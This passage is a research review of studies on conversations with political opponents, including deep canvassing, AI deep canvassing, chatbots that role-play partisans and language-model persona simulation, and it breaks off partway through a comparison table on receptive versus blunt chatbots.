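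This was learning about policy facts rather than opponents' views, and distrust should matter less when people are learning about views. A Republican may doubt a Democrat's figures on unemployment and still believe her when she says why she worries about it. In Brazil, participants reported learning more about their partner's positions, and the reasons for them, than people had predicted. However, Blattner and Rasocha had shown participants a profile listing eight of the partner's political opinions before the call, so it isn't clear how much they learned from the conversation.

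### Is it enough to see what opponents write?

A well-known Twitter experiment suggests that showing people posts from the other side, which would be much cheaper than arranging conversations, can backfire. In a study published in 2018, the sociologist Christopher Bail and colleagues paid American users to spend a month following an account that reposted messages from prominent people on the other side. Republicans became more conservative. Democrats moved slightly to the left, but that change was not statistically significant. The experiment measured people's own positions, so it doesn't show whether they understood their opponents any better.

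In a conversation, unlike on a feed, you can ask a person what they mean, and they have some reason to be polite to you. The Twitter experiment also differed in whose views people saw. Combs and colleagues point out that studies in which exposure made Republicans more polarized used prominent figures, larger groups or briefer interactions. They suggest that people find common ground more easily with an ordinary person than with a politician they already have strong opinions about. They also cite an experiment in which reading opposing arguments written by peers made people less polarized, especially conservatives.

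One-way exposure can work if people see the right material. Blattner and Rasocha showed some participants a three-minute video of people describing their own conversations with opponents, along with corrections of common misperceptions about the other side. In the short run, this reduced hostility about as much as a real conversation did. Viewers could not ask questions or reply, so the benefit must have come from what they saw and heard.

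Workshops run by Braver Angels, an American nonprofit, also rely mostly on listening. According to EGAP's *Q&A with Members Series*, an interview with researchers who studied the workshops, participants spend most of the time talking with members of their own party and learn from the other side without debating policy. EGAP's *Can Americans Depolarize?* (2022) reports that the workshops significantly reduced polarization in a randomized trial at four American universities. In the Colorado experiment, by contrast, people who talked only to their own side became more extreme, so it seems to help when each side also hears from the other.

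An assistant should probably be careful about whose words it passes on. If it summarizes the other side's case using politicians' speeches and viral posts, it could repeat the problem with the Twitter feed, even if every quotation is accurate. Reasons given by ordinary supporters may be more useful and more representative of what most opponents think.

### Why opponents rarely talk

Most people could have these conversations without a researcher's help, but they tend to avoid them. In Blattner and Rasocha's survey of more than 5,000 Brazilians, 40 percent had nobody from the other side among their five closest contacts. The average participant wanted about $8.40 to discuss politics with an opponent for half an hour, roughly twice as much as with an ally.

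Sixty-three percent of participants predicted that a conversation with an opponent would end in a hostile confrontation, compared with 9 percent for a conversation with an ally. The researchers paid for accurate predictions, so the answers probably weren't just a way of expressing dislike.

In the actual conversations, participants found their partners far more respectful than people had predicted, and 81 percent said they would like to meet their partner again. Tripodi reports that people in the United States enjoyed talking to opponents as much as talking to allies, although they had expected to enjoy it less. But the researchers gave people a topic and a private call with one other person, so the pessimistic predictions may still be right for arguments at a family dinner or in a comment section.

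People are less reluctant when they only have to listen. In *Bridging America's Divide on Abortion, Guns, and Immigration*, Belot and Briscese offered 2,500 Americans the chance to hear recordings of other Americans explaining their views. More than two-thirds were willing to listen to someone they disagreed with, and about 10 percent said they changed their view as a result. People may therefore be avoiding largely the confrontation rather than the opinion. If so, an assistant could have an advantage, because users don't have to face a real opponent.

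Voluntary conversations leave out many of the people who would benefit most. In Brazil, the conversations reduced hostility more than twice as much among participants who started out more hostile than average, partly because they had the most negative expectations. These were also the people most likely to avoid talking to an opponent. Blattner and Rasocha estimate that, at any budget, paying people modest amounts to take part would reduce hostility more than relying on volunteers. An assistant that explains opposing views only when users ask would have the same problem as a volunteer program, because the most hostile users are probably the least likely to ask.

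## What do perspective-getting conversations achieve?

Canvassers knock on doors unannounced, so they can reach people who would never volunteer to talk with an opponent. Some advocacy groups in the United States train canvassers in deep canvassing, a conversation of about ten minutes built around personal stories. The voter hears about the life of someone from an outgroup (a group the voter doesn't belong to), such as an immigrant or a transgender person. Researchers call this perspective-getting, which means hearing about another person's experiences and reasons from that person or from an account of them. It differs from perspective-taking, which means imagining yourself in the other person's position.

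Deep canvassing reduces prejudice slightly, sometimes for months. Nobody knows whether it also improves understanding, because the researchers measured other things.

### At the door

*Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation* (Kalla and Broockman, 2019) describes conversations between canvassers and voters about unauthorized immigrants in the United States. The canvasser first asks what the voter thinks about a policy and what considerations they see on each side. The canvasser shows interest in the answer and doesn't criticize it, even if it is hostile to immigrants. The canvasser then tells a story about an immigrant they know, or about their own life if they are an immigrant, and asks the voter to describe a time when someone showed them compassion when they badly needed it.

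The canvasser then helps the voter link the two stories. A man who remembers a neighbor paying his rent after he lost his job, for example, may see that an immigrant family could need similar help. The canvasser asks questions until the man makes this connection himself, and only then corrects common misconceptions, argues for the policy and asks whether the conversation has changed his mind.

The method rests on the idea that people resist arguments because giving in means admitting they were wrong. Stories are also harder to rebut. If a canvasser says that immigrants are a small share of the population, the voter can reply that they still compete for jobs, but the voter has no obvious reply to an account of what happened to someone.

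### The field experiments

*Durably reducing transphobia* (Broockman and Kalla, 2016) tested the method in Miami, where the county had recently banned discrimination against transgender people. Skepticism was reasonable, since the journal *Science* had just retracted a paper by other researchers about similar canvassing for same-sex marriage.

Broockman and Kalla recruited voters by mail for a series of online surveys on many topics, without mentioning canvassing. They then randomly assigned households to a conversation about transgender people or a control conversation about recycling. They compared only the 501 people who came to the door, since people who open the door to a stranger may differ from those who don't.

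People who had the conversation rated transgender people about 10 points warmer on the feeling thermometer than people who hadn't, and they were still more accepting three months later. They also became more supportive of the anti-discrimination law, but this effect appeared only once the survey explained what "transgender" meant. After both groups watched an advertisement attacking such laws, their support fell, but the gap between them remained.

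Kalla and Broockman's three later experiments involved 230 canvassers and 6,869 voters in seven places. None of the organizations had used the method before. The table gives the average effect across all follow-up surveys, compared with a short control conversation on an unrelated topic.

| Conversation | People reached, all groups | Effect (d) | Last survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transgender people, at the door (2016) | 501 | 0.16 | 3 months |
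| Immigrants, at the door, with stories | 2,374 | 0.08 | 3–6 months |
| Immigrants, at the door, arguments only | same experiment | 0.02 | 3–6 months |
| Transgender people, at the door, personal stories and a video | 1,858 | 0.08 | 1 month |
| Transgender people, at the door, video only | same experiment | 0.08 | 1 month |
| Transgender people, by phone | 2,637 | 0.04 | 1 month |

The arguments-only conversation kept the arguments and corrections but left out the exchange of stories, and it had no detectable effect. When the conversation included stories, voters strongly supported 33 percent of the pro-immigrant policies in the survey, compared with 29 percent in the control group.

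Conversations with stories also lasted longer, 11 minutes on average compared with 5, so the extra attention might explain part of the difference. The video experiment is some evidence against this, because adding personal stories made those conversations longer but not more effective.

Of the three later experiments, only the one on immigration followed people for more than a month. In its final survey, an average of about four and a half months after the conversation, the effect on policy views was still clear (d = 0.08), but the effect on prejudice had fallen to d = 0.05 and was no longer statistically significant by the usual standard.

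### Why small effects can matter

An effect of 0.08 is tiny by the usual conventions. If scores are bell-shaped, the average person who had the conversation would score higher than about 53 percent of the control group, compared with 50 percent if the conversation had no effect. Online experiments often report much larger effects, but many measure people minutes after the treatment.

If a hypothetical online exercise had an immediate effect of 0.30 that halved every week, the effect would be below 0.08 after two weeks and below 0.02 after four. Someone who wants to change how people think for more than two weeks should prefer the canvass, even though the online exercise's immediate effect is almost four times as large.

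The field estimate is also low because it includes people who came to the door and then declined to talk. Among those who gave their opinion, the estimated effect is 0.12. The surveys seemed unrelated to the canvassing, so participants had little reason to give answers to please the canvasser. The immigration canvass also took place before the 2018 midterm elections, while Donald Trump was warning voters about a caravan of migrants. Many other attempts to persuade voters at the door have had no detectable effect.

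The immigration conversation raised strong support by 4.7 percentage points for giving legal status to high school graduates who came to the country illegally as children. That is about one extra strong supporter for every 21 people who came to the door. Kalla and Broockman warn that a campaign would need a very large number of conversations to shift public opinion noticeably. A popular assistant could easily have that many, which makes small effects more useful, but also more worrying if someone other than the user chooses which way opinions shift.

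These voters were also less typical than people chosen by knocking on doors at random would be. For the immigration experiment, the researchers invited 217,600 registered voters to the first survey, and 7,870 (fewer than 4 percent) answered.

### Which part of the conversation works?

The early experiments combined several kinds of storytelling, so they couldn't show which ones mattered. Kalla and Broockman (2023), in *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?*, separated three:

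- **Analogic perspective-taking:** voters recall something from their own lives that resembles the outgroup's experience, such as a time when others judged them for being different.
- **Vicarious perspective-giving:** voters tell a story about a member of the outgroup whom they know.
- **Perspective-getting:** voters hear a story about a member of the outgroup.

Across three field studies, leaving out the prompts for the first two didn't make the conversations less effective. Conversations that used only perspective-getting still durably reduced prejudice, and a survey experiment gave similar results. The voter's own story doesn't seem necessary, even though it looked like the emotional center of the conversation. Other evidence on recalling one's own experiences isn't encouraging either. *Antidiscrimination Interventions, Political Ads on Transgender Rights, and Public Opinion* reports mixed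 results from two experiments with short exercises, one of which asked people to remember being discriminated against.

Listening may also matter less than the canvassers' training implied. *Listen for a change?*, by Kalla, Broockman and two colleagues, reports an experiment in which professional canvassers talked by video with 1,485 Americans about unauthorized immigration. The researchers randomly varied whether the canvasser told a story about an immigrant and, separately, whether the canvasser listened attentively and without judgment. The story changed attitudes for at least five weeks. Good listening made people think better of the canvasser and consider the issue more carefully, but it didn't make the story more persuasive.

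Roni Porat, one of the researchers, concludes in Hebrew University's *Does Listening Really Change Minds?* that listening has "clear interpersonal value" but may do less to change minds than people thought. Listening could still matter in door-to-door canvassing, where a voter who feels judged can end the conversation before hearing any story, whereas participants in the video experiment had already agreed to talk.

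If hearing a story is enough to change attitudes, software should be able to produce much of the effect. *Deep Canvassing Using AI Reduces Prejudice Toward Undocumented Immigrants* (Costello, Pennycook and colleagues) reports an experiment in which 1,108 American adults talked with a language model about either immigration or smartphones. The immigration conversation reduced prejudice (d = −0.12) and increased support for pro-immigration policies (d = 0.14) immediately afterward. Five weeks later, the reduction in prejudice was still detectable, at about 2.6 points on a 100-point scale. These effects look larger than those of door-to-door canvassing, but the comparison is unfair because the first measurement came right after the conversation.

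In the conversations that changed people most, the AI typically asked about the participant's experience with immigration, the participant said they had none, and the AI told a concrete story about an immigrant. Exchanges of information alone didn't predict a change. These patterns weren't assigned at random, so people who were already open to persuasion may have had more such conversations. But the finding fits the field experiments well.

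However, an AI has no immigrant friends or relatives, so any story it tells is either a real person's or invented, and users should be able to find out which. An invented story could be just as moving but teach people something false.

### What canvassers learned from voters

Canvassers also hear stories from voters. In *Voter Outreach Campaigns Can Reduce Affective Polarization among Implementing Political Activists*, Kalla and Broockman (2022) surveyed canvassers before and after three campaigns. Two campaigns, with 23 canvassers each, were about immigration. In the third, 104 canvassers phoned voters likely to lean Republican to try to persuade them to choose Joe Biden over Donald Trump. Almost all the canvassers were liberal, and voters told them a story in 74 percent of the conversations.

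Afterward, the canvassers rated Trump supporters 4.5 points warmer than the initial 17.9, and Republican voters 3.8 points warmer than the initial 30.6. Their ratings of their own side did not change. Nobody had set out to make them friendlier toward their opponents, and they didn't know the researchers were interested in this.

The study had no control group, so something else could have caused the change. Kalla and Broockman argue that an election should have made the canvassers more hostile, not less. But in the largest campaign, the election fell between the two surveys and the canvassers' candidate won, which may have made them more generous. The immigration campaigns produced similar changes without an election, but they involved very few people. Canvassers who had more conversations also tended to change more, which suggests the conversations mattered.

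When the researchers asked the presidential canvassers what had surprised them most, 26 percent of the answers described an emotional connection with a voter. In another 12 percent, canvassers said opponents were more varied than they had assumed, and about 7 percent described bad experiences. Learning that opponents differ from one another is a gain in understanding, but nobody checked the canvassers' impressions.

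Voters changed when they heard stories about immigrants, and canvassers apparently changed when they heard stories from voters. In both cases, the person who hears the story seems to benefit. An assistant that mainly listens may make users feel respected, but users have to do some of the listening to learn about their opponents.

### Did anyone understand the other side better?

None of the canvassing experiments reports testing whether voters could explain what the outgroup or the canvasser believed and why. The surveys measured policy views and prejudice, for example whether the voter would mind living near undocumented immigrants. A voter moved by a single sad story would count as a success, even if he couldn't give any reasons for the policy he now supported.

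The organizations also designed the conversations to shift people's views in one direction. Before the immigration experiment, canvassers spent about six weeks testing different questions on voters. They dropped one about a time when the voter had shown someone else compassion, because they felt it gave voters less of a sense of what unauthorized immigrants go through. The canvassers valued understanding as a means of persuasion, and they judged it by impression.

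A true story can also give a misleading picture of a group. In the second experiment's video, a transgender woman describes how a restaurant manager tried to make her use the men's restroom. Her story is good evidence of what happened to her, but it doesn't show how common such incidents are or what most transgender people want from the law. An assistant could add that information. *When hearts meet minds* (Adida, Lo and colleagues) describes perspective-getting and factual information as having complementary effects on the inclusion of refugees.

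Kalla and Broockman also suggest that if both sides of a dispute canvassed in this way, the effects on policy views might cancel out while people still became more tolerant of those who disagree. They didn't test this, but that outcome would be closer to what an assistant for understanding opponents should aim for.

Better evidence about accuracy comes from a study of couples. Eyal and colleagues asked one partner in each of 104 couples to predict how the other would answer 20 opinion questions. People who could use any strategy got 4.9 exactly right on average. Those who first spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life, as if they were the partner, got 4.0. Those who spent the five minutes asking their partner about all 20 questions got 8.6.

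Asking a partner what they thought helped people predict that partner's answers, but only on the questions the couple had discussed. The researchers had chosen questions whose answers were unrelated to one another. Political opinions are often more closely connected, so hearing an opponent explain one view may reveal more about their others. Still, hearing a moving story about one issue does not guarantee that the listener will understand the opponent's view on another.

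People also didn't notice how much asking had helped. On average, they thought they had got about 14 of the 20 right, with little difference between strategies. An assistant therefore can't rely on users to recognize when they need more information about their opponents.

Asking users to imagine the other side's position would be a poor substitute for these conversations. In Eyal and colleagues' experiments, imagining another person's perspective made people slightly less accurate on average in judging that person (d = −0.23), although about two-thirds of the people surveyed expected it to help. In *Be Mindwise*, Epley warns that it can push opposing sides further apart, presumably because people rely on what they already believe about each other.

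Imagining themselves in someone else's position can make people more generous for a while. *Perspective taking can promote short-term inclusionary behavior toward Syrian refugees* describes a survey experiment with 5,400 Americans. Some participants imagined themselves as refugees, and everyone could then write to the president in support of refugees. The exercise made participants more likely to write, but the effect was short-term.

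An assistant can't do exactly what the successful partners did, because the user's actual opponents aren't in the conversation to answer questions. It can only report what such people have said or generate what they would probably say, so how much the user learns depends on whether those answers are accurate.

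## Can an AI that speaks for the other side correct what people believe about it?

An assistant can play the part of an opponent when no real one is available. For example, a chatbot told briefly to answer as an American who identifies as a Republican will take a Democrat's questions for as long as she likes. Researchers use the term "synthetic contact" for a conversation with an AI prompted to speak as a typical member of the other side.

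The main evidence comes from Lira Luttges and colleagues, who ran five studies with 3,960 American partisans. Talking to a bot that spoke for the other party probably made people's beliefs about that party more accurate, even though the bots exaggerated how far apart the parties are. It also made people warmer toward the other party, though most of the warmth was gone within a week.

### How wrong are partisans about each other?

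Some errors are very large. *Partisan animosity through the lens of blame* describes a survey in which people guessed that 32 percent of Democrats are gay, lesbian or bisexual, when the real figure was 6 percent. They also guessed that 38 percent of Republicans earn more than $250,000 a year, when about 2 percent do.

The errors can also be lopsided. On the five-point scale of environmentally conscious buying, Democrats' average guess about Republicans was 1.57 points too low, while Republicans' average guess about Democrats was only 0.19 too low (3.96, against a true average of 4.15). Republicans may have had the easier question, because concern for the environment is part of the popular image of a Democrat, so the gap doesn't show that they generally understand their opponents better. By contrast, *Misperceptions about out-partisans’ democratic values may erode democracy* found that each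 party underestimates the other's support for democratic principles.

A group's average guess can also be accurate when the individual guesses are not. The typical Republican was off by 0.70 points, but some guessed too high and others too low, so most of their errors canceled out in the group average.

### Are people more willing to talk to a bot?

The first study measured how much people would put up with to avoid talking with an opponent. Its 608 participants chose repeatedly between a three-minute conversation about immigration and a period of reflecting on their own death. After each choice, the researchers adjusted the length of the reflection until the two options seemed equally bad. Participants had to go through with their final choice, so they had a reason to answer honestly.

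That point averaged 9.65 minutes for a conversation with a real opponent and 5.06 minutes for one with an AI opponent (d = 0.34). The medians were much closer, at 3.38 and 3.00 minutes, so the typical participant disliked the human conversation only slightly more. Most of the difference in the averages comes from a minority who were extremely averse to talking with a real opponent. That minority still matters because programs that rely on volunteers are unlikely to reach them.

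Some participants later talked with a real opponent, and the researchers found no insults or profanity directed at a partner in any of these conversations.

### Did people learn what the other side believes?

In the second study, 248 Democrats and 252 Republicans guessed how the other party would answer the six questions about green buying. They then spent ten minutes talking to a chatbot built on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. Their task was to learn how the other party thinks about environmental policy. The bot's instructions specified its party but not its positions. Afterward, participants guessed again.

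Participants' guesses became more accurate by 0.39 points on average (d = 0.46). Democrats improved much more than Republicans. The typical error fell from 1.68 to 1.05 points among Democrats and from 0.70 to 0.54 among Republicans. Participants also became warmer toward the other party.

This study had no control group, so the conversation may not have caused all of the improvement. A Democrat who came away with only a vague sense that Republicans are less extreme than she thought would also guess better on all six questions, because they all test for the same kind of error.

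Some evidence suggests that the content of the conversation mattered. Democrats whose bot discussed topics closer to those of the six questions improved more, but the correlation was only 0.19, and Republicans showed no such pattern. Nobody asked participants to give their opponents' reasons.

### How can an inaccurate bot make people more accurate?

When the researchers gave the bots the same six questions, each bot's answers were more extreme than those of the people it represented. The Republican bot scored 3.08, compared with 3.73 for real Republicans, and the Democratic bot scored 4.58, compared with 4.15 for real Democrats.

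A bot like this can still help someone whose first guess was further from the truth than the bot's position. The average Democrat put Republicans at 2.16, so moving toward the bot's 3.08 meant moving toward the truth. The same bot would mislead a Democrat who started with a good guess. The table shows where four invented users would end up if they moved halfway or all the way to the bot's position. The first and third start from the average guesses in the study.

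| User's first guess | Truth | Bot | Error at first | Error after moving halfway | Error after adopting the bot's position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans: 2.16 | 3.73 | 3.08 | 1.57 | 1.11 | 0.65 |
| Republicans: 3.50 | 3.73 | 3.08 | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.65 |
| Democrats: 3.96 | 4.15 | 4.58 | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.43 |
| Democrats: 4.30 | 4.15 | 4.58 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.43 |

The third user's guess and the bot's position are on opposite sides of the truth, so she benefits from trusting the bot a little but loses from trusting it completely. This also helps explain how Republicans could improve even though their bot was further from the truth than their average guess. The bot was off by 0.43 points, but the typical Republican was off by 0.70.

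A bot that exaggerates is therefore most useful to people who know little about their opponents, and most likely to harm people who already understand them well. An assistant can't easily tell which kind of user it is talking to unless it first asks them to guess what their opponents believe.

### How faithfully do language models portray partisans?

Real Democrats and Republicans were 0.42 points apart on the green buying scale, while the two bots were 1.49 points apart, about three and a half times the real gap.

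Newer models have the same problem. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Bang, Kim and Min (2026) gave three models the age, gender, race, education, party and ideology of real survey respondents and had the models answer in their place. With OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol, the gap between the parties was 2.2 times as wide as among the real respondents, and answers within each party were less than half as spread out. With the two smaller models, the gap was 1.4 to 1.8 times as wide. GPT-6.1-Sol answered all of a person's questions at once, which may have made its answers more uniform, and the researchers tested it on only one survey.

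The simulated partisans also varied too little, which is as much a problem as the exaggerated gap. They mostly followed the party line on everything, while real people often disagree with their party on something. Someone who is conservative about taxes, for example, may not be conservative about the climate. A user who talked to ten simulated partisans might become more convinced that her opponents are all alike.

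Telling the models that real people hold mixed views didn't solve this. It mainly made the same simulated person give different answers when asked twice. Adjusting the answers to match poll results for each party removes the excess gap but can't restore the mixture of views that real individuals hold. Bang and colleagues got closer by giving each simulated person a level of interest in politics, a set of values and a few fixed departures from the party line. Even then, the errors were larger than the differences between two samples of real people.

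*When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) found similar exaggeration in four models from two families. Political views explain about 1.5 percent of the variation in how much confidence Americans have in banks, but they explained as much as 67 percent of the variation in the models' answers. Larger models did no better. The models also exaggerated group differences when tested on a survey of 63 countries, so the problem isn't confined to the United States. However, that test covered traits such as age, education and country rather than party.

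It is less clear whether models caricature one side more than the other. *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (2025) simulated more than 1,000 social media users in political debates and found that six models caricatured both sides, but right-leaning users more. In the synthetic contact study, however, the two bots differed from the people they represented by about the same amount. The results may differ because of the tasks, since imitating posts gives a model more room for hashtags and insults than answering questions about shopping does.

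Models are even less reliable at predicting how partisans would respond to an argument. In *Before You Poll with LLMs*, Wali and Tayyab (2026) had five models play the participants in America in One Room, the deliberative poll held in Dallas. The simulated participants read balanced briefings and answered the same questions about their opponents before and after. Real participants had become 0.21 points less hostile on a scale from 0 to 10, while those played by GPT-5.1 became 0.50 points more hostile. Participants played by three other models became less hostile, but by five to seven times as much as the real ones, and those played by the fifth barely changed.

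The comparison is not quite fair, because the real participants had also spent a long weekend talking to one another. But a second test suggests that the simulated people weren't responding to arguments the way real people do. When Wali and Tayyab replaced the briefings with articles on subjects such as the history of pasta, the people played by GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash became friendlier toward their opponents by 0.75 points. Users therefore have little reason to rely on what a simulated Republican says would change his mind.

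An assistant may do better if it describes the other side instead of role-playing it. Bang and colleagues cite earlier research showing that language models are better at describing how a group's opinions are distributed than at simulating its members. Before speaking as a Republican, for example, an assistant could say that most Republicans in a survey cared about the environmental effects of what they buy, and give the figures.

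### Does synthetic contact change feelings and choices?

The evidence on warmth is stronger than the evidence on accuracy because it comes from experiments with control groups. In the third study, 679 Democrats talked to a Republican bot about environmental policy, debated cats and dogs with another bot, or played a video game. Those who talked to the Republican bot rated their warmth toward Republicans at 29 on average, compared with 17 in both other groups (d = 0.58 and 0.59).

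The group that met the Republican bot had 198 people after exclusions, compared with 244 and 237 in the other two groups. If hostile people were more likely to drop out of this group, the effect would look larger than it was. However, the group's members were, if anything, slightly more extreme than those in the other groups, and a later study that measured warmth beforehand found a similar effect.

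The fourth study tested whether talking with an opposing bot would change what people did. 1,069 Democrats and Republicans spent five minutes talking with either an opposing bot about immigration or the cats-and-dogs bot. They then chose between three minutes of conversation with a real opponent and three minutes of reflecting on death. Sixty-seven percent of those who had talked with the opposing bot chose the conversation, compared with 61 percent of the others. The effect is modest and the evidence isn't overwhelming (p = 0.025), but it suggests that talking with a bot can lead people to conversations with real opponents instead of replacing them.

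In the fifth study, 1,104 Democrats talked for five minutes to a Republican bot about the environment or to the cats-and-dogs bot. The Republican bot raised warmth by almost 10 points (d = 0.46). A week later, the difference had shrunk to 1 point and was no longer statistically significant, though a rank-based analysis found a small remaining effect, about a fifth of the original.

In the last two studies, the bot had new instructions to be warm and funny, acknowledge what was reasonable in the user's view, and admit where its own side gets things wrong. This may make the conversation more pleasant, but it also makes the bot less typical, since many real Republicans and Democrats don't talk to their opponents this way. Lira Luttges and colleagues measured accuracy only with the earlier bot, so it is unknown whether people learn as much from the friendlier one.

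### What if the opponent agrees with you?

Kim and colleagues went further by deliberately making some of their bots untypical. They suspected that conversations reduce polarization when someone's opinions aren't what people expect from a member of their party. To test this, they varied the bot's party and opinions separately. Participants exchanged up to four messages with a bot that posed as a member of their own party or the other one, and that agreed or disagreed with a position the participant had written down.

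A Democrat who opposed tariffs, for example, might meet a Republican who opposed them too, or a fellow Democrat who supported them. The table compares three of the conversations with the fourth, in which the bot was an ally who agreed. Participants rated their satisfaction and willingness on five-point scales.

| Conversation partner | Affective polarization (points) | Satisfaction | Willingness to talk politics with that party again |
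|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent who agrees | −5.3 | −0.28 | −0.63 |
| Ally who disagrees | −3.1 | −0.80 | −0.23 |
| Opponent who disagrees | −3.0 | −0.71 | −0.82 |

Both surprising partners reduced affective polarization without changing people's positions on the issue. Only the opponent who agreed did so mainly by making people warmer toward the other side rather than cooler toward their own.

The result for the disagreeing opponent is doubtful. The researchers had told every bot to stay civil, and 37 percent of people who talked to this one didn't notice that it mostly disagreed with them. When the researchers excluded those people, the effect was smaller and no longer significant. With the disagreeing ally, 46 percent didn't notice the disagreement, but the effect held up without them. These checks are imperfect, because people who notice disagreement may differ from people who don't.

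Participants liked the agreeing ally best, and they trusted AI less after any of the other conversations. This is awkward for any company that wants to offer those other conversations, since users can always go back to an assistant that agrees with them. But the willingness figures look worse than they are, because participants were asked about talking to the party the bot represented, and most people already prefer talking to their own party.

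After at least a month, the effects on warmth and affective polarization had disappeared. The only clear difference left was that people who had met a disagreeing ally still saw their own party as further from their position.

This experiment can't show whether participants came to understand their opponents better, because the researchers had no record of what the other party thought about each participant's chosen statement. The agreeing opponent made the other party seem closer, but the researchers assigned the bot to agree whether or not real opponents would. If most Republicans support tariffs, a Democrat who talks to a Republican bot that opposes them, and then adjusts her estimate of Republicans' views to match, has become friendlier but less accurate. Participants rated the surprising bots as poor representatives of their parties, but still changed their estimates after talking to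 them.

### Why did people become warmer?

Lira Luttges and colleagues think the main reason is that the bot told people things about their opponents that contradicted the stereotype. They had another AI model score 4,012 conversations and found that the political bots differed from the cats-and-dogs bots more in how much they did this than in friendliness or empathy. But the scoring rules gave the lowest score to any bot that didn't represent a social group, so the cats-and-dogs bots were bound to score badly.

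The third study gives a better clue. Its cats-and-dogs bot was about as friendly as its Republican bot and slightly more empathetic, but people felt warmer toward Republicans only after talking with the Republican bot. It could still matter that a pleasant machine claimed to be a Republican.

Among Democrats, people whose guesses improved more also tended to warm more, though the correlation was weak (0.22). Republicans warmed by about 3.5 points, but how much they warmed was unrelated to how much their guesses improved, so something other than corrected beliefs must have affected them.

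Violated expectations are another possible explanation. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, the two surprising conversations together reduced affective polarization by 2.7 points more than the two predictable ones. But the same pattern would appear if people like whoever agrees with them and extend that feeling to the person's party. An agreeing opponent would then make the other party more likable, and a disagreeing ally would make one's own party less likable, even if neither surprised anyone. The experiment can't separate these explanations, but varying how much participants expect the bot to agree could help.

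The third possibility is that a bot removes the social threat. Nobody loses face in front of a machine, so people may be able to consider what it says instead of defending themselves. An experiment by Kim, Dennis and Smith (2025), in *Conversational Agents Powered by Generative Artificial Intelligence Improve Understanding*, offers some support. People who were uneasy about talking to opponents were more satisfied after discussing an issue with an AI than after reading an article, and they felt they had learned more. But reading an article poses no social threat either, so removing that threat may not explain the difference, and feeling that one has learned is weak evidence of learning.

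None of these experiments compared an AI opponent with a human opponent in the same conversation. Political conversations between people can also raise warmth, as Rossiter and Carlson found with the 2020 election, so replacing the person with an AI may matter more for getting people to start talking than for how the conversation affects them.

### Does correcting beliefs reduce hostility?

Researchers have often tried to correct misperceptions by showing people what the other side believes, without conversation. Some early results were encouraging. According to *Partisan animosity through the lens of blame*, Ahler and Sood found that correcting people's ideas about who belongs to the other party made them less hostile.

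*Correcting misperceptions of partisan opponents is not effective at treating democratic ills* (Dias, Aarslew and colleagues, 2024) presents the most thorough case against relying on such corrections. The researchers reviewed 67 statistical tests from 12 studies and judged the evidence for them weak. In their own experiments, with 2,846 Americans, they changed what people believed about the other party's members, policy views and support for undemocratic practices, but this had no consistent effect on hostility. *Correcting misperceptions of opposing party won't reduce polarization, study finds*, a summary from the journal that published the study, adds that the researchers showed some people false statistics that made the other party look worse, and that these people accepted the statistics but became no more hostile.

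The findings of Dias and colleagues fit the weak link between accuracy and warmth in the synthetic contact study. A conversation can improve both, but probably not because one causes the other. A statistic about Republicans makes a Democrat's beliefs about them more accurate, while talking with a reasonable-sounding Republican, even an artificial one, may also change how she feels about them.

The corrections did change what people believed, which is the goal of an assistant meant to improve understanding. An accurate belief is worth having even if it doesn't make anyone friendlier toward the other side.

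A bigger problem is that these beliefs are unstable. When Dias and colleagues surveyed 9,810 partisans repeatedly over a year, the same person's estimates of the other party's support for violence and undemocratic practices often moved by 16 to 23 percentage points between surveys. Hostility was much steadier. Many people apparently have no settled belief about their opponents to correct, and make a new guess each time someone asks. The researchers estimate that these swings would outweigh the effect of any correction within a month for many people.

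People also return to the news and to friends, who may contradict the correction. *Correcting misperceptions of the other political party does not robustly reduce support* (Druckman, 2023) found that corrections had no effect when people also received competing information. In the synthetic contact studies, the researchers measured only warmth again after a week, so nobody knows whether Democrats' more accurate guesses about Republicans lasted that long.

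## Should the assistant listen, argue, or make the user argue the other side?

An assistant can present an opposing view by asking about the user's reasons before offering any others, by arguing bluntly against the user, or by having the user make the opponents' case. In experiments, a chatbot that listened left people warmer toward their opponents than a blunt one did, although both moved people's positions about equally. Making people argue against their own view worked less well with an AI than researchers expected. The researchers did not report testing whether people could state their opponents' reasons afterward, so the results mostly concern feelings and positions.

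### What counts as listening?

In a text chat, people can judge whether someone is listening only by what that person writes. In *Conversational receptiveness* (2020), Yeomans, Minson and colleagues define the term as language that communicates a willingness to engage thoughtfully with opposing views. They trained an algorithm to recognize this language and used it to score government executives who argued about policy in pairs. Executives who scored high were more popular with their partners as teammates and advisors. The executives' own judgments of how receptive they had been did not predict this popularity.

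*Conversational receptiveness transmits between parties and bridges ideological conflict* describes an updated version of the algorithm, which gives by far the most weight to phrases that acknowledge the other person's point or agree with part of it, such as "I understand" and "you are right." Hedges and positive words raise the score a little, while negations and words like "just" and "simply" lower it. "Because" also lowers the score, but by so little that an assistant could explain its reasons with almost no penalty for using the word.

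The table shows an invented reply, written both ways, to a user who says the city needs rent control to keep families in their homes.

| Style | Reply |
|---|---|
| Unreceptive | "No, rent control doesn't keep families in their homes. Landlords simply stop building, and they won't repair what they already own." |
| Receptive | "I understand why you want families to be able to stay in their homes, and I agree that rents have risen fast. I think rent control might sometimes work against that, since some landlords build less and put off repairs." |

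Both replies disagree with the user and give the same two reasons. The second reply should work better if people who feel heard have less need to defend themselves. They may also consider what they are told more carefully and think better of the person telling them.

To test whether people take advantage of a polite opponent, the team that updated the algorithm had 729 Americans write to a political opponent, after training about half of them to use receptive phrases. Another 2,328 people from the opponent's side then wrote back. Replies to the trained writers were more receptive (d = 0.31), but this effect was only about a seventh as large as the training's effect on the writers themselves.

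### Does a listening chatbot do better than a blunt one?

*Reducing political polarization through conversations with artificial intelligence* (Hruschka and Appel, 2026) tested whether receptive language also works when an AI uses it, in two experiments with 1,035 American participants. Each person gave their position on the war in Ukraine, the budget deficit, guns and energy, and wrote a few sentences about the issue on which they were most extreme. They then sent at least six messages to a chatbot that argued against that position. The chatbot was built on a small, older OpenAI model, and participants knew it was an AI.

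One bot avoided receptive language. Another used it and also asked questions, a combination the researchers call receptiveness with active listening. A comparison group chatted pleasantly with a bot about firefighters. The table shows the listening bot's advantage over each alternative, with both experiments combined.

| Outcome | Compared with the firefighter chat (d) | Compared with the blunt bot (d) |
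|---|---|---|
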